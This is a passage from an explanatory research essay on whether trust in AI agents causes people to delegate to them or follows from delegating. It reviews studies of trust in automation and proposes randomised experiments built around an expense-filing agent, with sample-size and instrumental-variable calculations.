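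Sheridan's explanation should also apply to Ruth. She depends on the agent, so she may want to believe it is dependable, whether or not she chose it. Required use is a better test of his claim than voluntary use, because people who chose to use an agent may also be defending that decision. Researchers would still need to separate Ruth's wish to trust the agent from what she learns by watching it work.

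Researchers in Germany measured how trust changed while people used automation the experiment had assigned to them. In a driving simulator, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while their car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale before the drive and after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Among the 15 people whose car worked properly, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72.

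For the other 16, chosen at random, the car malfunctioned halfway through and stopped safely at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the end of the seven manoeuvres, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 47 other people and found a similar fall and recovery in trust. However, trust did not fall significantly after the malfunction (from 5.75 to 5.67) among those who had learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and had practised for it. This suggests that trust depends on how a result compares with people's expectations, as well as on whether the system succeeded.

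The researchers assigned the malfunction at random, so the fall in trust is good evidence that people learn from what happens while they use automation. The evidence that use itself raises trust is weaker. The experiments had no comparison group that answered the same questions over the same period without using the automation, so the gradual rise in trust could partly reflect people getting used to the simulator or the questionnaire. The experiments also can't show whether choosing the automation adds to trust, because they didn't compare people who chose it with people assigned to use it. Even in that comparison, the two groups could see different results from the automation. Researchers could solve this by pairing each assigned participant with one who chose the automation and showing both the same results.

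### Models with a feedback loop

If trust affects delegation and delegation affects trust, a small difference can grow. Mathematical models make it possible to work out how much, but many of them leave out half of the loop. According to the review of mathematical models, Lee and Moray described trust in their simulated plant with an equation of this form:

trust in this run = a × trust in the last run + effects of performance in both runs + effects of faults in both runs + chance

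The equation has no term for whether the operator used the automation. It measures performance by the output of the whole plant, which also depends on what the operator does by hand. The equation therefore predicts that an operator who ran the plant well manually would come to trust the automation more, even though he had learned little about it.

Guo and Yang's model predicted people's trust better than Lee and Moray's. But their model assumes that people find out immediately after every task how the automation performed. This is true in an experiment where everyone sees the results, but not for someone like Ruth.

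Gao and Lee's model connects trust to decisions. Trust moves part of the way towards what the operator believes the automation can do, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards what she believes she can do herself. Her preference for automation is the difference between them:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × believed capability of the automation + chance

new self-confidence = (1 − s) × old self-confidence + s × believed capability of the operator + chance

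preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

The number s sets how quickly trust and self-confidence change. When s is small, trust changes slowly, which researchers call inertia. According to the review, the model reproduces the inertia found in experiments, but Gao and Lee needed to test it on a wider range of data.

In the model, information about both capabilities is available. Suppose instead that a programmer learns what the agent can do only when she delegates. Her self-confidence is 60 out of 100, the agent's capability is 80, and s is 0.2. If her trust starts at 65, she delegates, and her trust rises to 68 after one task and about 78 after ten. If it starts at 55, she does the work herself and, leaving chance aside, her trust stays at 55. Chance could occasionally push her trust above her self-confidence for long enough that she tries the agent.

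The same problem affects self-confidence. A programmer who always delegates her tests stops finding out how well she would write them herself. If her skill declines, or if she was always better than she thought, her self-confidence may not reflect it. She would then be deciding whether to delegate with an accurate view of the agent but a mistaken view of her own skill.

A loop also makes the effect of trust harder to measure. Suppose a demonstration raises the second programmer's trust from 55 to 62. She starts to delegate, and after ten tasks her trust is about 78, which is 23 points higher than it would have been without the demonstration. Only 7 of those points came before she delegated. The same demonstration would raise another programmer's trust from 40 to 47, but that programmer would still work by hand. If researchers measured trust only after the ten tasks, they would greatly overestimate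 how much the second programmer's trust had to rise before she delegated.

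## Which experiments could separate trust as cause from trust as consequence?

To separate trust as a cause of delegation from trust as a consequence of it, researchers would need one experiment that changes people's trust and records what they delegate, and another that changes what they delegate and records their trust. The two experiments described here are proposals, and nobody appears to have run either in full with an AI agent, although several studies have run parts of them.

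Both could use the same task. Suppose a company's employees can use an agent to file their expenses. The agent reads a receipt, chooses a budget, fills in a form and submits it. For each of twenty receipts, an employee can file the claim herself, check the agent's form before it is submitted, or let the agent submit it unchecked. She earns a small bonus for a correct claim and loses money for a wrong one.

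Many people would choose the middle option, using the agent but checking its work, even if they trusted it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people at a technical university in Milan rated their trust in an AI that answered questions about videos. After each answer, they said what they would do with a similar video in future. In the 64 trials where they gave the highest trust rating, they chose to delegate fully 27 times and to use the AI but verify its work 37 times. In the calculations below, delegation means letting the agent submit a claim unchecked.

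Researchers could run a real agent on the twenty receipts once and replay its work to everyone, so that each receipt would have the same outcome for every employee who delegated it. Biswas and colleagues similarly wrote their AI's answers in advance because a live language model's accuracy varies from one trial to the next.

### Changing trust and recording delegation

To test whether trust affects delegation, researchers would randomly assign each employee one of six messages.

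| Message | What it tells the employee | What it may change besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Good record | The agent filed 94 of 100 claims correctly in one test | Knowledge of which claims suit it |
| Audit | An outside auditor tested the agent and approved it | Fear of blame, sense of permission |
| Explanation | The agent compares every receipt with the company's rules | Knowledge of the rules, and so self-confidence |
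| Poor record | The agent filed 78 of 100 claims correctly in another test | Knowledge of which claims to avoid |
| Undo | Employees can withdraw any claim within a day | Perceived risk, which is its purpose |
| Neutral | The agent accepts photographs and scanned documents | Little |

All six messages could be true. An agent may get 94 of 100 simple claims right but only 78 of 100 complicated ones, and each employee would read about one of the two tests. The researchers should tell everyone about both tests afterwards.

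Employees would decide what to do with all twenty receipts before seeing any results, so the agent's early successes or failures could not affect their later choices.

The researchers would also ask employees about expected accuracy, self-confidence, the harm a mistake would do, the effort of filing and checking a claim, and what they thought the study was about. If the audit message raised trust but also convinced employees that nobody would blame them for the agent's mistakes, the researchers could detect this from the answers.

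### From a message to an effect of trust

A message that meets certain conditions is an instrument, a source of random variation that changes trust and can affect delegation only through trust. Researchers can then estimate the effect of trust by dividing one difference between the groups by another:

effect of trust = change in delegation / change in trust

Suppose the good record raises trust by half a standard deviation compared with the neutral message, and raises delegation from 50 to 55 per cent of claims. The estimated effect of trust on delegation is then 5/0.5, or 10 percentage points per standard deviation of trust.

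This requires many more people than most studies of trust have had. If each person makes one choice, a standard formula for the number of people in each group gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of five points. Detecting the change in trust would take only about 63 people per group. A study can therefore be large enough to show that its message changed trust but far too small to show whether delegation then changed. Yazan and colleagues had about 200 people with a warm assistant and 200 without, enough to reliably detect a difference in reliance of about 14 points, before any gain from statistical adjustment.

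Even with 1,560 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of trust on delegation would run from about 3 to 17 points per standard deviation of trust. If the message raised trust by only a quarter of a standard deviation and delegation by 2.5 points, each group would need about 6,270 people.

Six groups of 1,560 come to 9,360 people. Pochampally and colleagues paid each student $20 for about 45 minutes with a live agent. At that rate, payments would total about $187,000. Biswas and colleagues paid up to £5.25 for an online study with a simulated AI. If everyone received that maximum, payments would total about £49,000.

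Using all twenty of each person's choices would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of twenty, because one person's choices resemble each other. If any two of a person's choices correlate at 0.3, each group would need about 520 people instead of 1,560.

### When the instrument fails

The calculation assumes that the message affects delegation only through trust, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. If it works by another route as well,

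estimate = effect of trust + (change in delegation by other routes / change in trust)

Suppose that 3 of the 5 extra points of delegation arose because the good record also made people think filing by hand was a waste of effort. Trust would account for the other 2 points, so its real effect would be 2/0.5, or 4 points per standard deviation. The calculation would still give 10, because it divides all 5 points by 0.5.

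A message that barely changes trust makes this problem worse. If trust rose by 0.1 standard deviations, a one-point side effect would add 10 points to the estimate. A friendly manner would therefore be a poor instrument if it affected trust as little as warmth did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

The calculation can also go wrong if the message lowers some people's trust. Suppose it raises trust by one standard deviation in three-quarters of employees but lowers it by the same amount in the rest, who think it sounds like advertising. Average trust rises by half a standard deviation. If each standard deviation of trust is worth 10 points of delegation to the first group and 30 to the suspicious one, the average change in delegation is

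0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0

The estimate would be zero, although trust increases delegation for everyone.

Using several messages provides a partial check. Suppose the good record raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations and delegation by 5 points, the audit raises them by 0.3 and 3, and the poor record lowers them by 0.4 and 4. All three give an estimate of 10 points of delegation per standard deviation of trust. If the audit raised delegation by 9 points instead, its estimate would be 30, and the researchers should suspect that employees took the auditor's approval as permission. Matching estimates would not rule out a shared side effect. For example, employees could infer from all three messages what the researcher hopes they will do, and the messages that make this clearer could also change trust more.

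The undo message can help to separate trust from perceived risk. Merritt's cheerful film changed both trust and liking, which left one equation with two unknowns. A second message supplies a second equation. Suppose the good record raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations, lowers perceived risk by 0.2 and raises delegation by 6 points, while the undo message leaves trust alone, lowers perceived risk by 0.4 and raises delegation by 4 points. Then

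0.5 × effect of trust + 0.2 × effect of lower risk = 6

0.4 × effect of lower risk = 4

Lowering perceived risk by one standard deviation raises delegation by 10 points, so the effect of trust is 8 points. This estimate is valid only if the messages affect delegation solely through trust and perceived risk, and if the researchers measure both well.

Economists have used this kind of instrument to study beliefs about people. In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) randomly changed the amount the second player sent back and told only the first player about the change. First players who expected more back because of this change sent more money, so their beliefs affected their actions.

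The result may not apply to trust in a partner, because the random process gave the first player a reason to expect more money but no reason to think better of the other player. An experiment with the expense agent could copy this design by having a clerk correct a random share of the agent's mistakes and telling employees how large that share was. This would test whether employees delegate more when they expect a better result, but their opinion of the agent might not change.

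### Testing whether trust carries the effect of a better agent

An instrumental variable can show that trust affects delegation without showing how much of a better agent's effect on delegation occurs through trust. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes experiments that address this and rely less on comparisons between people who happen to differ in trust.

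In a parallel design, researchers randomly assign people to one of two experiments. In the first, they randomise only the treatment, such as whether an employee tries a better or a worse version of the agent. In the second, they randomise both the version and the mediator, trust. If the better version raises delegation by 10 points in the first experiment but by only 6 in the second, when trust is the same for both versions, then trust accounts for 4 of the 10 points.

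That subtraction needs two assumptions. The first is that a given level of trust has the same effect whether the employee arrived at it herself or the researchers produced it. The second is that, for each person and not just on average, trust has the same effect with either version.

Researchers cannot set trust to a chosen level, so they would need the parallel encouragement design. In its second experiment, they randomly encourage the mediator, here trust, to rise or fall, or leave it alone. For the expense agent, they could use the good record to raise trust, the poor record to lower it, and the neutral message to leave it alone. The messages must affect delegation only through trust, and must not move anyone's trust in the opposite direction to the one intended. The design allows the agent's version to affect delegation directly, which is an advantage over using the version itself as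 an instrument for trust.

Imai and colleagues show how much these designs can help by using a simulated population, based on an experiment that tested whether a news story affects opposition to immigration through anxiety. They calculated the range of indirect effects that each design would leave possible without assuming that anxiety has the same effect on opposition whichever story people read. The true indirect effect among people who read the negative story was 0.301, or about 30 percentage points.

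| Design | Possible indirect effects |
|---|---|
| Randomise the story only | −0.175 to 0.825 |
| Parallel | 0.090 to 0.693 |
| Parallel encouragement | 0.026 to 0.718 |

The usual experiment could not even show whether anxiety increased or reduced opposition. Both parallel designs could show the direction, but they left a wide range of possible effect sizes. These ranges ignore sampling error, so a real experiment would be less informative.

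Showing in one experiment that reliability raises trust, and in another that trust raises delegation, would not be enough to show that reliability affects delegation through trust. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) gives an example in which a treatment raises a mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the treatment's effect through the mediator is −0.2. This happens because the treatment mostly raises the mediator in people for whom the mediator lowers the outcome.

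A reversal like this is less likely with trust. In Imai's example, the mediator lowers the outcome for 40 per cent of people, and it is hard to see why so many employees would delegate less because they trusted an agent more. If more trust never made anyone delegate less, and a better agent never lowered anyone's trust, the indirect effect could be zero but not negative.

*Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* proposes a design that is easier to run, in which researchers randomise the treatment and, separately, whether people receive information about the proposed mediator. For example, researchers could ask about white and black presidential candidates and tell some respondents that both candidates are Republicans. If the candidates' race affected those respondents' opinions less, assumptions about party might explain part of its effect.

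Similarly, each employee could try one of two versions of the expense agent, and half of the employees could then learn that both versions had scored 92 per cent on the same test. Suppose people delegate 10 points more to the better version without this information but only 4 points more with it. Expected accuracy would then plausibly explain some of the 10-point difference. The six-point drop would also include any change in how much the version itself affects delegation once people know the score.

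Imai and colleagues also describe crossover designs, in which each person experiences both treatments. An employee could use the better version of the agent, rate her trust, and return two weeks later to use the worse version with a message meant to restore her earlier trust. The design assumes that her first session does not affect her second. They cite a survey experiment on immigration that found little carry-over after about two weeks, but an employee is likely to remember an agent that lost her money.

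### Changing delegation and recording trust

The experiment on trust as a consequence would randomly give employees one of four roles:

- Choosers decide which of the twenty claims to delegate.
- Assigned users must delegate the same claims that a particular chooser delegated.
- Watchers see the agent file those claims for somebody else.
- Manual filers do all the claims by hand and see none of the agent's work.

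Assigned users and watchers are yoked to a chooser, so they see the same successes and failures in the same order. Everyone rates their trust before and after the twenty claims. Final trust can then be compared between roles that differ in one respect. Watchers differ from manual filers in what they have learned about the agent, assigned users differ from watchers in having depended on it, and choosers differ from assigned users in having made the decision.

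Suppose average trust at the end is 5.0 among manual filers, 5.6 among watchers, 5.7 among assigned users and 5.9 among choosers. The 0.6-point difference between manual filers and watchers would come from seeing results, the 0.1 points between watchers and assigned users from depending on the agent, and the 0.2 points between assigned users and choosers from choosing it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two roles would require about 390 people in each role.

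The researchers must compare everyone in each role. Comparing only the choosers who delegated a lot with the rest would bring back the problem that Chen and Risen found in free-choice experiments, where a choice partly reveals what people already preferred.

Yoking can also create a difference that isn't caused by choosing. Suppose half of all employees start with trust of 40 per cent and never delegate, and the other half start at 80 per cent and always delegate. Suppose also that seeing the agent's results moves anyone's trust halfway towards 80 per cent. The choosers will finish at 40 and 80 per cent, averaging 60.

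Now suppose that assigned users get their sequences regardless of their own trust. Half of those who started at 40 have to delegate, and their trust rises to 60. The other half stay at 40, and everyone who started at 80 stays there. The average is 65, so choosing would seem to have lowered trust by five points, although nobody's trust changed because of the choice.

Researchers could prevent this by grouping people with the same starting trust before randomly assigning their roles. Or they could show both choosers and assigned users the agent's work on all twenty receipts, including the ones participants filed by hand, as Biswas and colleagues did with their questions.

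If only assigned users lose money when the agent fails, they may follow its work more closely than watchers do and so learn more. Paying watchers according to the same results would solve this but make them depend on the agent too. Paying only half the watchers this way would show how much having money at stake matters.

The experiment should also include an agent that performs worse than people expect. Watchers should trust it less as they learn of its failures. If assigned users or choosers still trusted it more than watchers did, that would be stronger evidence for Sheridan's idea that people want to trust what they depend on, or for the idea that they justify their choices.

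Forcing people to delegate at work may be impractical, but a company can encourage them to. *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) describes encouragement designs as a common alternative when researchers cannot run an ordinary randomised trial or make people comply with one. In these designs, researchers randomly assign the encouragement and use it as an instrument for what people do.

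To test whether delegation raises trust, the instrument would change delegation instead of trust. For example, the company could give a random half of its employees a button that sends a receipt to the agent with one click. If the button raised the share who used the agent from 40 to 70 per cent, and average trust by 0.15 standard deviations, then using the agent would have raised trust by 0.15/0.30, or half a standard deviation, among those who used it because of the button. The estimate would be too high if the button made the agent seem better designed. It also would not separate the effects of learning, depending and choosing.

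### Combining the experiments

An employee could take part in both experiments. She would read a message and make decisions on twenty receipts without seeing results, take one of the four roles for another twenty, and then choose freely for twenty more. The researchers would need 1,560 people for each message, not for each of the 24 combinations of message and role, because they could compare everyone who got one message with everyone who got another. The total would be 9,360 people, with 2,340 in each role.

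The table below gives the predictions for an agent that performs better than people expect, assuming that every message except the undo message affects delegation only through trust.

| Arm | Outcome and comparison | Trust affects delegation | Seeing results raises trust | Depending raises trust | Choosing raises trust | Only common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | Delegation | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
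| Good record | Delegation, against neutral | Higher | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Audit | Delegation, against neutral | Higher | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Explanation | Delegation, against neutral | Higher | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Poor record | Delegation, against neutral | Lower | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Undo | Delegation, against neutral | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
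| Manual filer | Trust | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Watcher | Trust, against manual filers | Same | Higher | Same | Same | Same |
| Assigned user | Trust, against watchers | Same | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Chooser | Trust, against assigned users | Same | Same | Same | Higher | Same |

More than one hypothesis may be true. If trust and delegation reinforce each other, the messages should change delegation and at least one of the roles should change trust. The undo message checks that the experiment can detect a change in delegation when trust stays the same. It cannot separate the hypotheses, because each allows perceived risk to affect delegation directly.

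It is hard to establish that two groups delegate equally. If the good record raised trust by half a standard deviation and the confidence interval for the record's effect on delegation ran from −1 to 1 point, the researchers could rule out an effect of trust larger than about 2 points per standard deviation. They could rule out very little if the interval ran from −6 to 8 points.

### Does asking about trust change the choice?

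People who rate their trust in an agent and then immediately say whether they want to delegate to it may try to give consistent answers. Chiatti and colleagues put the two questions on the same page. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. It is unclear how much of this association comes from people matching their answers. The choice was also about a future task, so nobody had to act on it.

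*Adjust for Trust* found that users switched to the AI's answer about as often whether or not they had to report their trust. But asking about trust could still strengthen its link with behaviour without changing the average switching rate, if it led people who reported high trust to delegate more and people who reported low trust to delegate less.

The expense experiment could test this by randomising whether employees answer the trust question before they choose. If the good record increased delegation only among those who answered the question, the question would be part of the explanation. If the good record raised delegation by five percentage points among people who answered the question and had no effect on the others, researchers would need about 3,130 people in each of the four groups, or 12,500 in total, to detect the difference.

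A cheaper solution is to estimate the change in trust and the change in choices in different people. Several hundred employees per message would rate their trust, only so that the researchers could measure how much the message changed it. Another 1,560 per message would make their choices before anyone asked them about trust. Because employees are assigned to the groups at random, the first group's change in trust is a good estimate of the second's. The second group could still rate their trust after choosing, in time for the researchers to match them for the four roles.

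Chiatti and colleagues propose to record delegation as it happens, including what people hand over, how they check the work and when they take back control. They suggest varying time pressure, the stakes and how competent the AI seems. Varying how competent the AI seems comes close to the experiment with messages. They have not yet carried out the study.

### Randomising repeatedly to study a loop

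An experiment with one message and one role can test each direction, but it shows little about how trust and delegation affect each other over weeks. To study this, researchers could randomise again each day. Each morning, they would randomly select which message an employee sees about the agent. On most days she would then choose freely whether to delegate or file by hand, but on some days they would randomly assign her to one or the other. She would rate her trust the next morning, before reading that day's message.

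Her free choices show how the message affects delegation on the same day. The days without a choice show how delegation affects trust the next day, and her trust cannot have influenced what she did on those days. Researchers could then work out how much the loop adds. If trust and delegation affect each other in proportion,

final change in trust = initial change / (1 − b × d)

where b is the effect of trust on the share of claims she delegates and d is the effect on her trust of moving from delegating nothing to delegating everything. If one standard deviation of trust raises delegation by 10 points, b is 0.10. If d is half a standard deviation, b × d is 0.05, and the loop enlarges an initial change in trust by only about 5 per cent.

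The loop could matter much more for someone close to a threshold. The programmer in the earlier example delegated only when her trust exceeded her self-confidence, so a small rise in trust made her start delegating every task. The average values of b and d would hide such cases, so researchers would also need to measure how the effects vary with starting trust and self-confidence.

Repeated randomisation also needs fewer people, because it compares each employee with herself. If her choices correlate at 0.3 and half of them follow a favourable message, about 110 employees making twenty choices each would be enough to detect a five-point effect. But the comparison assumes that yesterday's message no longer affects her. If she remembers that the agent did well in a test, the neutral message the next day will not return her trust to its starting level, and the experiment will underestimate the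 effect. She may also notice that the messages keep changing and stop believing them.

### Random order and public incidents

Some existing data contain random variation in trust. For example, Biswas and colleagues' experiment presented tasks in random order, and each additional percentage point of accuracy in the previous task raised people's first estimate of the AI's accuracy in the next one by 0.088 points, with a standard error of 0.023. The square of 0.088/0.023 is about 15, which is above 10, the minimum for an instrument by a common rule of thumb.

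But the resulting change in delegation would be small. Even if the association between belief and delegation in Biswas and colleagues' data is entirely causal, the five-point gap in first estimates between people coming from the 90 per cent task and the 30 per cent task should raise delegation by only about 2.4 percentage points. Detecting that on the first question of a task would take nearly 7,000 people in each group, and the data include 160 such questions after each task.

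The order of tasks may also affect delegation in ways other than through trust. Someone who had just finished the picture task, where the AI did best, had probably delegated more often and might continue out of habit. They might also feel more or less capable after answering questions about pictures than after checking grammar. An experiment could randomly assign accuracy levels to tasks, so that the AI was sometimes best at grammar. This would separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from that of the type of task, but people might still delegate out of habit.

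AI companies disclosed several incidents involving their agents in 2026, and users who learned of them may have lost trust for reasons unrelated to their own tasks. Researchers could also compare how much people delegated before and after a disclosure.

The companies also changed their products around the same time, which makes the effect of the disclosure hard to isolate. Suppose the share of sessions with automatic approval falls from 40 to 33 per cent at the company that disclosed an incident and from 40 to 38 per cent at a competitor. If users of both products would otherwise have behaved alike, the extra fall of five percentage points would be the effect of the disclosure. But if the disclosing company also added permission requests that week, those requests could account for some or all of the extra fall. A change of default, like the one Anthropic made in Claude Code, could even increase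 delegation while trust was falling.

The comparison with a competitor could understate the effect. News about one company's agent may make people wary of all agents, and the competitor's users would then delegate less too.

Even if the products did not change, a disclosure would be a poor instrument for trust. Users would learn from it that mistakes can do more harm than they thought, and employers may respond by restricting what agents can do. Both could reduce delegation regardless of what a user expects of her own agent. Researchers would also need surveys of users' trust that began before the incident.

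Researchers could learn more from users whose employers had kept the same version of an agent and the same rules throughout. A company could also send a notice about a past incident to a random half of its users a week before the rest, and survey a sample of both halves. It should not delay a notice that users need to protect themselves, so this would be acceptable only for incidents that no longer pose a risk.
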